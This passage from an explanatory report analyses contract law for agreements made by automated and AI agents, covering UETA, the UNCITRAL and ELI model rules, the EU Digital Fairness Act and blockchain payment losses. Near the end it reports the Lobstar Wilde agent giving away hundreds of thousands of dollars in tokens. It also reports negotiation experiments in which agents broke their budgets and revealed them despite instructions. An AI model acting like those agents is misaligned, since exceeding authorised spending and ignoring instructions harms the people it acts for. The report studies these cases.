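Almost all of these cases involve startling facts. The Amadios were elderly, spoke little English and misunderstood the document, and the bank knew about their son's finances. Because all of these facts were present, we can't tell from the decision whether the Amadios would have won if they had spoken fluent English, or if the bank had known less. *Williams* is even less of a guide, since the appeal court never decided whether the furniture contract was unconscionable.

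Such cases show which facts judges consider relevant and that courts will sometimes undo a signed contract, but not how often ordinary claimants succeed. Broader evidence suggests that success is uncommon. Cheong and Zou list five later Singapore cases in which claimants relied on the test in *BOM v BOK*, and all five failed. They also cite Boliek's *Upgrading Unconscionability* (2022), which drew on more than 7,000 American decisions, analysed 814 of them in detail, and found "a small but significant success rate" for claims about certain online terms. Even that study covers only disputes that reached a judge.

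An overcharge of £3,000 on coffee is far from any of the leading cases, and no decision settles it. Very few buyers would pay to take the question to court. Captain Cook College's students were also unlikely to sue, because many did not realise they had taken on a debt. Their case reached the High Court because a regulator could look at thousands of enrolments together and see what had changed when the phone calls stopped.

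## Statutes and model rules written for automated contracts

Legislators have also written rules for contracts that computers make. The oldest date from the 1990s, when a typical example was a factory's stock system reordering parts from a supplier's system. The rules make clear that such contracts can be binding, but they are much less help to someone whose software has made a bad one.

### Contracts that nobody read

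The main American statute is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), which the Uniform Law Commission published in 1999 for states to adopt. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, 49 states have adopted it, and New York has its own statute. Congress passed the E-SIGN Act in 2000. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* treats UETA, E-SIGN and the UCC as the starting point for deals that an AI tool makes for its user.

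Section 14 of UETA lets two "electronic agents" form a contract with each other. An electronic agent is any program that acts or responds without a person reviewing each step. Ohio's version, available on the legal database Trellis, applies "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what the agents did or the terms they reached. In the official comment, the drafters predicted something like today's AI agents. They wrote that programs might one day learn from experience and act autonomously, and they invited courts to read the definition accordingly.

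E-SIGN has a similar rule. A court cannot refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person who would be bound. Other law determines when an action is attributable.

In most of the United States, then, the café chain cannot escape its coffee order by showing that nobody at the company saw it. But section 14 leaves the terms of the contract to ordinary law, so it does not determine whether the supplier must honour a price of £0.80.

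### UETA's rules on errors

Section 10 of UETA covers changes and errors in electronic messages, and its first clause applies if the parties have agreed on a security procedure for detecting them. For example, the café chain might agree to send every quantity twice, and the supplier might agree to compare the two figures. The agent sends "500 kg" twice, a fault turns one figure into 5,000, and the supplier's system skips the comparison and accepts the larger order. The chain can avoid the order because it followed the procedure and the supplier would have caught the error by doing the same. The procedure would not help if the agent had chosen 5,000 itself, because both figures would match.

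The second clause protects an individual who makes an error while dealing with another person's electronic agent. A shopper who types 11 bags instead of 1 on a website can avoid the order if the site gave no chance to prevent or correct the error. The shopper must tell the seller promptly after discovering the error and take reasonable steps to return the goods, or destroy them if the seller asks. A shopper who has used the goods or benefited from them loses this right. Websites have confirmation pages partly because they usually protect the seller from such claims.

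The third clause leaves any other change or error to other law, including the law of mistake, and to the parties' contract. The fourth clause stops the parties from varying the second and third by agreement, so a website's terms cannot take away the shopper's right.

### Whose error does UETA excuse?

The second clause applies only if the individual made the error, and made it in dealing with the electronic agent *of another person*. If a shopper's own agent orders 11 bags by mistake, neither condition is met, so the shopper cannot use the clause to undo the purchase, even if the agent gave them no chance to check the order. The opportunity to correct the error has to come from the seller's system. A shop that displayed a confirmation page has provided one, even if the agent clicked straight through it.

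UETA attributes acts to a "person", which includes a company, but gives this right only to an "individual", so the café chain could not use it. The official comment also limits the clause to human error, on the grounds that someone who makes a mistake while dealing with a machine may have no chance to correct it before the other side ships the goods. Both limits weigh against the argument that if the law treats the agent's acts as the user's, it should treat the agent's errors the same way.

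The clause doesn't fit a shopper who mistypes a request to Dots, even though the shopper has made an error in dealing with an electronic agent run by another person, OpenAI. The clause requires the shopper to notify the person who received the mistaken order and to return what that person supplied, and that person is the shop, not OpenAI.

The clause is more useful to people dealing with someone else's AI agent. Suppose a woman selling a coffee grinder tells the café chain's agent in a chat that she will take £90 but means £900. If the agent accepts at once, without repeating the price and asking her to confirm, she can probably avoid the sale by telling the chain promptly and returning its money, because she is an individual dealing with another person's electronic agent. Developers of agents for the American market therefore have a legal reason to make those agents confirm terms with strangers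 as well as with their own users.

Other countries have similar rules for typing errors. Article 14 of the UN's 2005 convention on electronic contracting lets a person, including someone typing on behalf of a company, withdraw the mistaken part of a message sent to another party's automated system. The convention applies only to international contracts, but Singapore and Australia have put similar provisions in their domestic statutes. In England, the Electronic Commerce Regulations 2002 let a customer rescind an online order if the seller gave them no way to find and correct input errors, unless a court orders otherwise. A user might argue that this covers an agent's input errors too, but the argument would rarely help because most shops have a review page.

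### The UN model law

UNCITRAL adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 and published it with a guide for legislators (UNCITRAL, 2025). A model law has no legal force until a country enacts it. This one covers both deterministic and non-deterministic systems and, like UETA, prevents courts from rejecting a contract solely because no person reviewed it.

Article 7 deals with attribution. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for deciding whose act something was, that procedure applies. Otherwise the action belongs to the person who used the system to take it, even if that person did not know what the system was doing. The guide's factors for identifying that person include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The café chain's order therefore belongs to the chain rather than to the company that trained the model, although the chain may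 have a claim against that company under other law.

A party cannot escape attribution solely because the outcome was unexpected. If the agent orders 5,000 kg instead of 500, the order is still attributed to the chain. Attribution only identifies the person behind the action, and other rules, including article 8, determine the consequences.

Under article 8, unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the other side may not rely on an automated system's action if both of these conditions are met:

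- The party to whom the action is attributed could not reasonably have expected it.
- The other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the first party did not expect it.

The guide's starting principle is that a business bears the risk of what its automated systems produce, and article 8 is an exception. It covers programming errors, garbled transmissions, outside interference, and surprising results from a system that worked as designed. This last case matters for AI agents because often no one can point to a bug. The first condition is objective and depends on the circumstances when the system acted. A party can meet the second by showing either what the other party actually knew or what a reasonable person in its situation would have known.

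This resembles the common-law rule on unilateral mistake, except that the common law requires the mistake to concern a term of the contract. The mistake defence in *Quoine* failed because of that requirement.

### The £0.80 listing under article 8

Suppose the supplier in case A trades in a country that has enacted article 8, and its pricing program listed the coffee at £0.80 because it had lost its data feed. The supplier must first show that it could not reasonably have expected that price. This should be easy if the program had worked properly for years. It would be much harder if the same fault had produced a £0.80 listing in March and the supplier had done nothing about it.

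If the program is an AI system, a counterparty could argue, as under section 154 of the Restatement, that the program's user already expected occasional errors. If this argument succeeded, article 8 would almost never apply to AI systems, for which it was mainly written. The guide refers to the circumstances of "the particular action", which suggests a narrower test of whether the supplier could have expected this price on this listing.

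The second condition is that the chain knew, or was in a position to know, that the supplier did not expect to sell at £0.80. A reasonable buyer who had seen the "fresh stock" label and last month's £8 invoices would have suspected an error.

Only the agent had the information. The guide's test is what a reasonable person "in the same situation as the party" would have known, but the guide does not explain whether that situation includes the files the party's software has read. It should, because the chain gave the agent access to those invoices so that it could judge prices. On that reading, the chain cannot hold the supplier to the £0.80 price. Article 8 does not replace that price with £8, so the likely result is no sale, with the chain getting its £400 back under other law.

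If an employee typed £0.80 instead, article 8 probably doesn't apply, because a person made the error. The supplier would have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which article 8 leaves in place.

The article can help buyers too. If a café chain has bought 500 kg of coffee every month for three years and its agent orders 5,000 kg, the supplier should wonder whether the order is a mistake, and the chain could not reasonably have expected it. But if the agent orders because it misread a price, the supplier just sees a customer buying coffee at the listed price, so the chain fails the second condition and has to pay.

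Article 8 might not have changed the result in *Quoine*. The exchange's terms made filled orders irreversible, which a court could treat as an agreement to exclude the article. Even without those terms, the judges would have had to decide when B2C2 should have known that the traders did not expect the price. The guide fixes the relevant time for the article's first condition but not for this second one. B2C2's director learned of the error the next morning, so the same disagreement between the majority and Mance IJ would have arisen.

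### Why article 8 is optional

Article 8 is in square brackets, which means a country can enact the rest of the model law without it. According to the guide, the drafters thought existing law could already deal with unexpected outputs. They worried that a special rule might interfere with basic concepts in national contract law and with established trade practice, but they kept the article as an option because some countries might find it useful.

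The article also departs from UNCITRAL's usual principle that the same law should apply however the parties make their contract, so different rules apply to the £0.80 listing depending on whether software or an employee made the error. But the drafters' confidence in existing law looks optimistic after *Quoine*, in which five judges could not agree on what it required.

In 2023 UNCITRAL's working group also considered a rule on a party's state of mind. One suggestion was to let courts infer it from how a system was designed and the circumstances in which someone put it into operation. This is close to what the *Quoine* majority did with B2C2's programmer. The drafters dropped the idea because legal requirements about knowledge and intention vary so much, and left judges to work out what is relevant in each case. That is understandable for a text meant to suit every legal system, but courts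 in any country that enacts the model law will still have to decide whether a warning that only the agent has seen counts against its user.

### Terms that businesses can write for themselves

Two firms that trade regularly can agree on their own rules without waiting for a statute. The European Law Institute (ELI), which drafts model laws, is working with UNCITRAL on contract terms that firms could copy into a framework agreement or that an online marketplace could impose on its users. The 28 May 2026 version, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), is a working draft that the ELI has not yet approved or adopted.

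Under the draft, each firm bears the legal effects of what its own system does. Four alternative clauses then deal with surprises.

| Option | When the system's user is released | Notice required | If notice is late or missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The action is an "unexpected outcome" as the contract defines it | None | No effect |
| B | The user could not reasonably have expected the action, and both sides agree to set it aside | Prompt notice, then a joint review | Not specified |
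| C | As in A, but the user can choose to accept the action instead | Prompt notice either way | Not specified |
| D | As in A | Prompt notice | The user stays bound |

Suppose the café chain and its supplier have agreed that no order will exceed 1,000 kg. On Friday night the chain's agent orders 5,000 kg, and on Saturday the supplier spends £2,000 roasting it. The chain notices on Monday. Under option A, the chain is not bound by the order, and the terms don't provide for warning the supplier of this. Under option B, the chain has to ask the supplier to release it from the order, and the supplier will probably refuse because it has already roasted the coffee.

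Options C and D release the chain if Monday counts as prompt. Option C lets the chain game the rule by accepting the order if coffee prices rose over the weekend and rejecting it if they fell. Option D is the best of the four for most traders because it specifies what happens if the user stays silent. The parties could improve it by replacing "prompt" with a fixed period, such as 24 hours, that both sides' software could apply.

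None of the four options requires the supplier to have known that anything was wrong. This is a large departure from article 8, which protects a counterparty that had no reason to suspect an error. Whether it is fair depends on how the contract defines an unexpected outcome, and the draft offers three definitions. The first covers actions outside limits written into the contract. Here the supplier has little ground for complaint, because it could have programmed its own system to reject any order above 1,000 kg. The second covers actions that depart from the user's own settings. If the 1,000 kg limit existed only in the chain's settings, the supplier would bear the loss from an instruction it never saw. The third depends on what the parties could reasonably have expected, which brings back the uncertainty that the terms are meant to remove.

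The same terms could settle case A easily. If the framework agreement limited prices to within 20% of the last invoice, a listing at £0.80 would be an unexpected outcome under the first definition. The supplier could send a notice on Monday morning without having to prove what the café chain or its agent had noticed.

### Rules for consumers' agents

Consumers rarely negotiate framework agreements. In 2025 the ELI adopted its *Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts*, which are a model for legislation and, like the UN model law, not themselves law. They cover more than the UN model law does. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner explain that they deal with both the effects of using an assistant to make contracts and the contract under which the consumer gets the assistant. The second part matters because a consumer who has to pay a shop for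 an unwanted order may have a better claim against the assistant's supplier.

The European Commission has since proposed binding rules on some of the same issues. Its Digital Fairness Act, published on 11 November 2026, would apply to any business that offers consumers software that can make contracts for them. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) explains the main provision, article 26. Consumers would have to choose, when they first use an agent, whether to confirm every contract, only some (for example, those above a set price) or none. They could change this setting at any time.

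If the agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract, or has another conflict of interest, the agent would have to disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation whatever the setting. A shopper could therefore let an agent buy groceries unsupervised, but the agent would have to ask before buying coffee whose maker had paid for the recommendation. Using an agent would not waive any consumer rights. Article 26 would not cover financial services.

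These are mainly rules about approval and disclosure. They would prevent some bad purchases, but a consumer who had turned off confirmation could still have to argue mistake over a misread price. The Act is also some way from taking effect. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the European Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply only 12 months after the final text came into force.

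### A stop function required by law

Releasing someone from a contract does little good if a program keeps performing it. Article 36 of the EU's Data Act addresses this problem for smart contracts, which are programs, usually on a blockchain, that carry out a transaction when its conditions are met. Businesses that supply smart contracts for data-sharing agreements must include a way to stop or interrupt them, partly to prevent further accidental executions. They must also make it possible to archive the transaction data and the program's code, so that past transactions can still be audited after a shutdown.

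The requirement covers only agreements to share data, so it wouldn't apply to the program that paid the final £3,000 for a party in a hall that had already burned down, even though the café chain needed a stop function there. Such a function also raises the question of who may use it, because a customer who can stop a mistaken payment can also stop one that is due.

Article 36 began to apply on 12 September 2025. Two months later the European Commission proposed deleting it, as part of a package to simplify EU digital law. Developers should check the current text before relying on it.

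### Has anyone adopted the new rules?

No country appears to have enacted the UN model law yet, which isn't surprising two years after its adoption. The European Commission has at least considered using it. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission seeks to address legal uncertainty of AI-driven automated contracts*, reported that the options under discussion included integrating the model law into EU law or issuing recommendations and voluntary contract terms, and that an outside study was due in 2026.

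Countries may be less likely to adopt article 8 than the other articles. Its wording draws partly on article 13 of UNCITRAL's 1996 model law on electronic commerce, which included rules on who bears the risk of a mistaken or unauthorised message. More than 90 countries have enacted the 1996 law, but UNCITRAL (2026), in a note on combining its electronic commerce texts, reports that few adopted those rules. It suggests that the rules may have put countries off because they dealt with the substance of contract law. Article 8 does too, and this time UNCITRAL has told countries that they can leave it out.

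Until a court applies article 8, the text mainly shows what delegates from many legal systems could agree on. They agreed that a user should normally answer for a system's surprising output, and that an exception might be reasonable if the other side should have seen the problem. Judges elsewhere could cite this agreement as evidence of a sensible rule. But a café owner can't tell from article 8 how obvious an error must be. Courts will have to work that out case by case, as with "unconscionable" in the UCC, and the decisions may come slowly if most disputes are over a few hundred pounds of coffee.

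There is little sign of a uniform US law on AI agents. The Uniform Law Commission's *New ULC Study and Drafting Committees (Feb 2026)* (2026) announced projects on deed fraud, pets in divorce cases and cash payments, among others, but none on contracts made by AI. The commission also lists study committees on state governments' use of AI and on payment fraud. None of the acts it approved or debated in July concerned AI agents, according to Stradley Ronon's *Uniform Law Commission Approves Four New Acts at Annual Meeting* (2026).

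CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* reports that US Senator Mark Warner wants a federal registry of trusted AI agents and duties like those of a fiduciary, who must put a client's interests first. Stan (2026), in *Delaware AIC*, describes a Delaware proposal to give an AI agent its own legal entity, which could sign contracts, own property and be sued within a supervised trial scheme. If such an entity bought the coffee in its own name, the supplier would normally have a claim against the entity rather than the café chain, so a careful supplier would want to know how much money the entity had.

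A state could also amend section 10 of UETA so that users could reverse their own agents' errors. The change would take only a few words, but it would make shops bear the losses from mistakes by software they did not choose or configure. A shop can add a confirmation page for human customers, but it cannot control whether a customer's agent reads it properly. The agent's provider is better placed to prevent the error, but section 10 does not mention providers.

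## Irreversible execution: what went wrong on blockchains

Suppose the café chain's agent pays £4,000 in advance for coffee, and a court later cancels the contract. If the agent paid by card, the company's bank may be able to reverse the payment even if the supplier refuses to cooperate. If it paid in cryptocurrency, the company has the same legal right to its money, but no bank can reverse the payment.

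### Why nobody can recall a confirmed payment

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers share. Giancaspro describes it as a ledger that users can change only by consensus, with a complete copy on each computer in the network. A payment goes through four steps:

1. The sender signs an instruction with a private key, a secret number that controls the money at one address on the ledger.
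2. Computers on the network check that the signature is valid and that the address holds enough money. They don't check whether the sender meant to pay, or whether there was a valid contract behind the payment.
3. One computer puts the payment into a new batch of transactions, called a block, and the others add that block to their copies.
4. Later blocks build on that one. Removing the payment would mean persuading most of the network to switch to a different version of the ledger.

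Ethereum, the main blockchain for smart contracts, normally treats a block as final after about 15 minutes. From then on the sender's key is no help, because it controls only the money still at the sender's own address. The sender's bank doesn't keep the ledger, so it has nothing to correct. (The exchange in *Quoine* could cancel trades the next day because its customers' balances were entries in its own records.)

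A court can't recall the payment either, because nobody runs Bitcoin or Ethereum the way a bank runs its accounts, so a judge has nobody to order to reverse it. But a judge can order the supplier to make a new payment of the same amount to the café chain, and can punish a supplier who refuses. That works well against a coffee merchant with a warehouse in Bristol, but it is nearly useless if the supplier is known only by an address on the ledger.

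### Ways of getting the money back

The easiest solution is for the recipient to return the money voluntarily. If that fails, the sender needs to find someone else with control over it.

That is often a cryptocurrency exchange. Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* explains that victims in England usually follow stolen assets along the public ledger to a business that holds its customers' keys, and intercept the assets there. Some tokens, though not Bitcoin, also have an issuer that can freeze or move them. The main examples are stablecoins, which a company issues and tries to keep at a fixed value, usually one dollar. If the café chain had paid in a stablecoin, the issuer could freeze the supplier's tokens, though it would probably want a court order first.

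The remaining option is to change the software. On 18 April 2026 attackers took tokens worth about $292 million from Kelp DAO and moved about $71 million in ether, Ethereum's currency, to Arbitrum, a secondary network that runs on top of Ethereum. Arbitrum's Security Council has 12 keys, any nine of which are enough to change the network's software in an emergency. Within days the council added a temporary function, used it to move the ether without the attackers' key, and removed it, all in one transaction. Only a further decision by the network's governing body could then release the money, according to the Arbitrum Security Council's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026). The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* reported that this body voted to release it for the victims, but that a court order would probably block the transfer.

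The council recovered roughly a quarter of what the attackers took. By the end of April, other firms and individuals in the industry had pledged more than $300 million to a relief fund, so most of the help for victims came from new money rather than recovered funds.

A smaller blockchain, Gnosis Chain, went further. After attackers took $128 million from the trading service Balancer in November 2025, the people who run Gnosis Chain's computers blocked the attackers' address, trapping about $9.4 million. Releasing that money required a hard fork, a change to a blockchain's rules that every computer must adopt to stay on the same ledger. The fork took place on 22 December. Operators who failed to upgrade faced penalties ranging from suspended rewards to the possible loss of their security deposits, according to Yellow's *Gnosis Chain Hard Fork Recovers $9.4M From November Balancer Exploit*.

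HodlFM quotes a participant in the forum debate who asked what would stop the network from rewriting its ledger more often in future. The worry is reasonable. Travers Smith points out that the people in charge could trace stolen money to the wrong address and take it from someone innocent, who would then have a claim of their own. A judge would normally hear from that person before the money was taken, or soon afterwards.

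### Three costly errors

The best-known blockchain losses drew attention because the sums were large or the story was funny. Nobody counts ordinary errors, such as a £40 payment to the wrong address, so these incidents can't show how often payments go wrong. They are also weak evidence about AI agents, because most involved people or conventional software.

The exception is Lobstar Wilde, an AI agent that posted on the social network X. Nik Pash, an engineer at OpenAI, built it and gave it its own cryptocurrency wallet on 20 February 2026. Two days later a stranger asked it for four units of the cryptocurrency SOL, worth about $310, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent sent him 52.4 million LOBSTAR tokens, about 5% of all that existed. HodlFM valued them at $441,788, while the agent, in a post quoted by ForkLog, put the loss at a quarter of a million dollars. Both figures probably exceed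 what the stranger could have sold the tokens for, because selling so many of a minor token would push down its price.

According to BlockEden.xyz's *The Lobstar Wilde Incident* (2026), Pash said the agent had crashed and lost its state, the working record of what it had been doing. Some users suspected a publicity stunt. The public ledger shows the transfer, but the explanation depends on Pash's word. A cap on the size of each payment would have prevented the transfer. There is no sign that the stranger returned the tokens.

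This was a gift rather than a contract, but English judges dealt with a similar mistake in *Kelly v Solari* (1841). An insurance company had paid a widow on a policy that had lapsed over a missed premium, which its directors had known about but said they had forgotten. The judges held that someone who pays money because of a mistaken belief can recover it, even if they were careless, unless they meant to pay whatever the facts were. Pash could argue that his agent had also forgotten something, although a court would first have to treat the agent's error as his. The stranger could reply that anyone who gives an AI agent a wallet and lets it talk to the public has accepted the consequences. That reply would be convincing for a gift of $310, but much less so for one about 1,400 times as large.

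A person made the most expensive of the three errors. On 12 March 2026 someone used the website of Aave, a blockchain lending service, to exchange $50.4 million of a dollar-linked token for Aave's own token, and received about $36,000 worth. The Block's *Aave and CoW Swap publish dueling post-mortems* (2026) reports that the order went through a pool of tokens worth about $73,000. The price in such a pool rises with every purchase, so an order this much larger than the pool pushed the price far above the market rate.

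Aave's website had displayed a warning that the order would have a 99.9% price impact, meaning it was large enough to move the price so far that almost all the money would be lost. The user, on a phone, ticked a box accepting a possible total loss. An Aave engineer quoted in DeFi Rate's *A $50M Lesson* said that the user had simply accepted a terrible quote and received 0.7% more than the quoted amount.

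CoW Swap, the service that carried out the exchange, was more critical of its own role. An outdated technical limit had made its system reject quotes that would have returned $5 million to $6 million. A trading firm then won two auctions to fill the order on better terms but never completed the trade, and the system had no way to detect this and alert anyone. These faults explain only a small part of the loss. Even the best quotes would have lost about 90% of the money, so roughly $45 million of the loss was due to the size of the order itself.

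Aave responded by blocking trades with a price impact above 25% unless the user turns the protection off in the settings. CoW Swap conceded that a confirmation box is "a blunt instrument when the stakes reach $50M". Aave was holding $110,368 in fees for the user, who had apparently not contacted either company by the time The Block published its report three days later.

The user would struggle to recover the rest in court. The warning was accurate and the user got what the quote promised, so there was no mistake about a term of the contract. An American judge could add that someone who ticks such a box has accepted the risk. Titan Builder, which assembles blocks for Ethereum, extracted about $34 million from the transaction, and a trading bot made about $9.9 million. The bot's operator may well have designed it to profit from badly priced orders, and in *Quoine* the majority thought that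 setting out to exploit a type of mistake could matter. But the user had no contract with Titan or the bot's operator, and English law on restitution usually requires the benefit to have passed directly from the claimant, whereas here it passed through several trades first.

Two days before that exchange, some of Aave's borrowers were harmed by an error they had no part in. They had borrowed against wstETH, a token that represents ether its owner has locked up to earn rewards. Aave uses a price feed to decide when collateral no longer covers a loan, and then lets other traders buy the collateral to repay the loan. On 10 March a newly installed program with authority to adjust the feed's settings lowered the price by about 2.85%. LlamaRisk's *Post-Mortem* puts the resulting sales at roughly $26.6 million. The Block's *Aave suffers oracle glitch, triggering $26 million in unfair wstETH liquidations*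 (2026) counts 34 affected accounts and traces the error to two settings that did not match.

LlamaRisk, which advises Aave on risk, noticed the unusual sales within minutes, but they had already gone through. Better testing before the program went live would probably have caught the problem. Because the sales also paid off their debts, the borrowers lost mainly the discount at which other traders bought their collateral, not the full $26.6 million. TokenLogic's *[Direct To AIP] wstETH CAPO Oracle Incident User Reimbursement* proposed paying them 513.19 ether, worth roughly $1 million that spring, from Aave's funds.

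The facts resemble those of *Quoine*, where a failed price feed also triggered forced sales. Under the majority's reasoning, the borrowers would have had trouble cancelling the sales, because their mistake was to assume that the platform worked properly. Aave avoided that dispute by leaving the sales in place and offering compensation. A platform with money and a reputation to protect can do this without changing a blockchain, and the traders who bought the collateral keep it.

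### A market crash during an auction

An outside event caused trouble for MakerDAO, another lending service on Ethereum. MakerDAO lent a dollar-linked token to customers who put up ether as security. If the ether's value fell too far, a program auctioned it, repaid the loan and returned any surplus to the borrower. The designers expected competition among bots to keep the auction prices fair.

On 12 March 2020, as markets fell worldwide early in the pandemic, ether lost more than a third of its value in a day. Heavy trading congested Ethereum, and fees rose sharply. Most of the bots bidding in MakerDAO's auctions of borrowers' ether couldn't get their bids recorded in time. A few bidders offered close to nothing and won about $8 million of ether. Borrowers who would normally have got some of their ether back received nothing. MakerDAO could have prevented this with a minimum bid or a way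 to pause the auctions quickly. Later that year, holders of its governing token voted against compensating the borrowers.

A borrower in England who claimed frustration would probably lose. The purpose of the arrangement was to sell the security when prices fell, and a severe crash only made a foreseeable risk worse. The borrower could respectably argue that an auction with one bidder is radically different from the competitive one both sides had assumed. But frustration releases people from duties they have yet to perform, and the program had carried out every step within hours. The borrower would need an order for the return of the ether, or its value, from bidders who had followed the auction's rules and might be impossible to identify.

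MakerDAO's borrowers had almost no chance to stop the auctions, because the event that upset the arrangement also triggered its performance.

### Is code law?

Some blockchain users would say that none of these people has a legitimate complaint. They believe that "code is law". DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* defines this as the theory that any activity on blockchain software is permissible if it follows the code's logic.

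A smart contract's code determines what the program will do, but that alone doesn't entitle the person who ends up with the money to keep it. There is still a serious argument for letting the outcome stand. Anyone can inspect the published code before putting money into the contract, and many people choose smart contracts because they don't want to depend on a judge's sense of fairness. If courts can add unwritten rules afterwards, nobody can be sure which trades will stand.

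Australia's highest court rejected a similar argument about cash machines in *Kennison v Daire* (1986). A man had closed his bank account but kept the card. He used it at an offline machine, which the bank had programmed to pay out up to $200 without checking the balance. He argued that the bank had consented to the withdrawal by programming the machine that way. The judges upheld his conviction for theft because the bank had not agreed to give money to someone without an account.

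The first big test on a blockchain came in 2016 with The DAO (short for "decentralised autonomous organisation"), an investment fund run by smart contracts. Its members were to vote on which projects to support. Dhanoa writes that it raised more than $160 million from over 10,000 people and held about 15% of all ether. Its published terms gave the code priority over any description in plain English. In June one of its creators announced a flaw common to Ethereum's smart contracts, along with a fix, and said that The DAO's money was safe. Less than a week later someone used the flaw to drain about 3.6 million ether, then worth $50 million to $60 million.

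On a strict view of "code is law", the attacker was entitled to keep the drained ether, but most of Ethereum's users disagreed. The DAO's rules locked the ether for several weeks, and in July the network, without a court order, adopted a hard fork that moved it to a new contract from which investors could withdraw it. A minority kept using the old ledger, now called Ethereum Classic, which has never had as large a following.

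The fork may show only that people protect their own money, though it is often cited as proof that even believers in irreversible code will abandon it when the loss is large enough. The DAO held so much of the currency that many of those deciding whether to rescue it had either invested in it or held ether that would have fallen in value if the attacker had sold.

The argument was more successful in a New York court. In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg took about $110 million from Mango Markets, a trading and lending platform that ran on smart contracts. He pushed up the price of Mango's token by trading with himself, then borrowed other customers' money against his holdings. Tighter limits on borrowing against a thinly traded token might have stopped him. He returned part of the money under a deal that Mango's token holders approved, but insisted he had followed a "successful and legal trading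 strategy".

A jury convicted Eisenberg in 2024 of wire fraud and two commodities offences. On 23 May 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian threw out all three convictions, as Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) reported. He set aside the commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought those charges in the wrong district. He acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because the evidence did not show that Eisenberg had made a false statement to Mango. The platform had no terms of service, and no evidence at trial showed that using its "borrow" function created a duty to repay. Eisenberg had not lied about his collateral either, since the platform measured its value automatically.

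Prosecutors appealed. In a brief filed that December, they argued that the word "borrow" implies repayment, and that Mango told borrowers in its user guide to pay interest and keep enough collateral until they had repaid the loan. They also pointed out that people controlled the program and could pause it, as they did in response to Eisenberg. The prosecutors seem right about the word's meaning, because under the objective theory of contract, a reasonable person who presses a button marked "borrow" expects to repay. But the judge's reading has some basis, since many blockchain lenders rely only on collateral, which a borrower who never repays forfeits.

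Even if the acquittal stands, it does not establish that Eisenberg could keep the money. Prosecutors had to prove a false statement beyond reasonable doubt, whereas a customer suing for restitution faces a lower standard of proof and may not need to show that anyone lied. Mango Labs, a company connected with the platform, sued Eisenberg in 2023, arguing that the deal letting him keep the rest was invalid because he had obtained it under duress. This is an ordinary contract-law argument about a bargain between people, and it depends little on the code.

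In a similar American case, prosecutors charged two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, over $25 million they made by exploiting crypto trading bots. The trial ended in November 2025 when the jury could not agree on a verdict, and prosecutors asked for a retrial. DL News' *Court dispatch* describes a later hearing at which James's lawyer compared his client to Eisenberg and asked for the same result. Juries and judges in these criminal cases are deciding how far old offences extend, and have not decided that a program's output overrides contract law.

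### When a court order works

An English case shows that a court can get assets back if somebody is able to carry out its order. In February 2022 attackers took about $320 million from Wormhole, a service for moving tokens between blockchains, and later placed some of the proceeds in a lending application called Oasis. The company behind Oasis, Oazo Apps, did not have the attackers' keys, but the application's code had a known weakness. In 2023 the High Court ordered Oazo to use that weakness to move the assets out, which the code allowed.

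The order worked because Oazo was an identifiable company with the technical power to comply. Bitcoin's developers are much harder to treat that way. In *Tulip Trading v Van der Laan* (2023), a company that said it had lost access to its bitcoin claimed that the developers owed it a duty to help. The Court of Appeal thought the claim serious enough to go to trial, but did not decide whether the duty existed. Travers Smith, which acted in the case, thinks the answer depends on how much control a person actually has over the code. Arbitrum's Security Council has shown publicly that it can move other people's money, so by that measure it should expect more court proceedings.

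Blockchain services have also begun to rely on ordinary contracts. Aave and the trading platform Drift now publish terms of use that specify which law applies and where disputes are heard. Unlike Mango's customers, their customers have someone to sue and terms that a judge or arbitrator can start from. Those terms may also contain disclaimers that leave customers with little to claim.

None of this is much help to a café chain whose agent has sent £4,000 to the wrong place. The rescues on Arbitrum, Gnosis Chain and Ethereum each involved at least $9 million and the cooperation of many people, and no network will change its rules for so small a sum. If the agent paid a supplier with a known name and address, the company can sue for the money in the usual way, and the blockchain makes little difference. But if the agent paid a stranger who had posted an address on X, the company might not know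 whom to sue, however strong its legal case.

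## Experiments with AI agents that buy, sell and negotiate

Few of the blockchain losses involved AI agents, but researchers have tested agents directly by giving them money to spend and someone to bargain with. Gilbert + Tobin describe tests in which agents shopping for a mobile phone went over the user's budget 10% of the time, and nearly 20% of the time when the budget was mid-range. Agents also told sellers how much they could spend, despite instructions not to, and some paid more than the retail price.

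### The study behind the 10% figure

Those numbers appear to come from Zhu, Sun and colleagues' *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), although no agent in that experiment searched for a phone. The researchers collected details of 100 real products (cars, homes and electronics) and had pairs of AI models haggle over 50 of them. Each of nine models played both buyer and seller against every other model and against a copy of itself. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which the researchers had estimated with another AI model. The buyer was told never to exceed its budget, which ranged from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost. At the lowest budget, no deal could respect both sides' limits, so the buyer should have walked away.

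Seven of the nine models broke their budget in fewer than 5% of negotiations. The exceptions were GPT-3.5, at 6.25%, and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, at 11.76%. All the overspending happened with the three budgets below the retail price. If each budget level had an equal share of the negotiations, GPT-3.5 broke those three budgets about 10% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B about 20%, which may help explain the law firm's figures. Both models were weak by the standards of 2025, so their results are not a reliable guide to what Muse or Dots will do.

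OpenAI's o3 was the best negotiator overall but exceeded its budget in 2.73% of negotiations, while the much weaker GPT-4o-mini did so in only 0.36%. However, every model stayed within its budget when it had enough money to pay the market price, as the café chain's agent does when it buys coffee.

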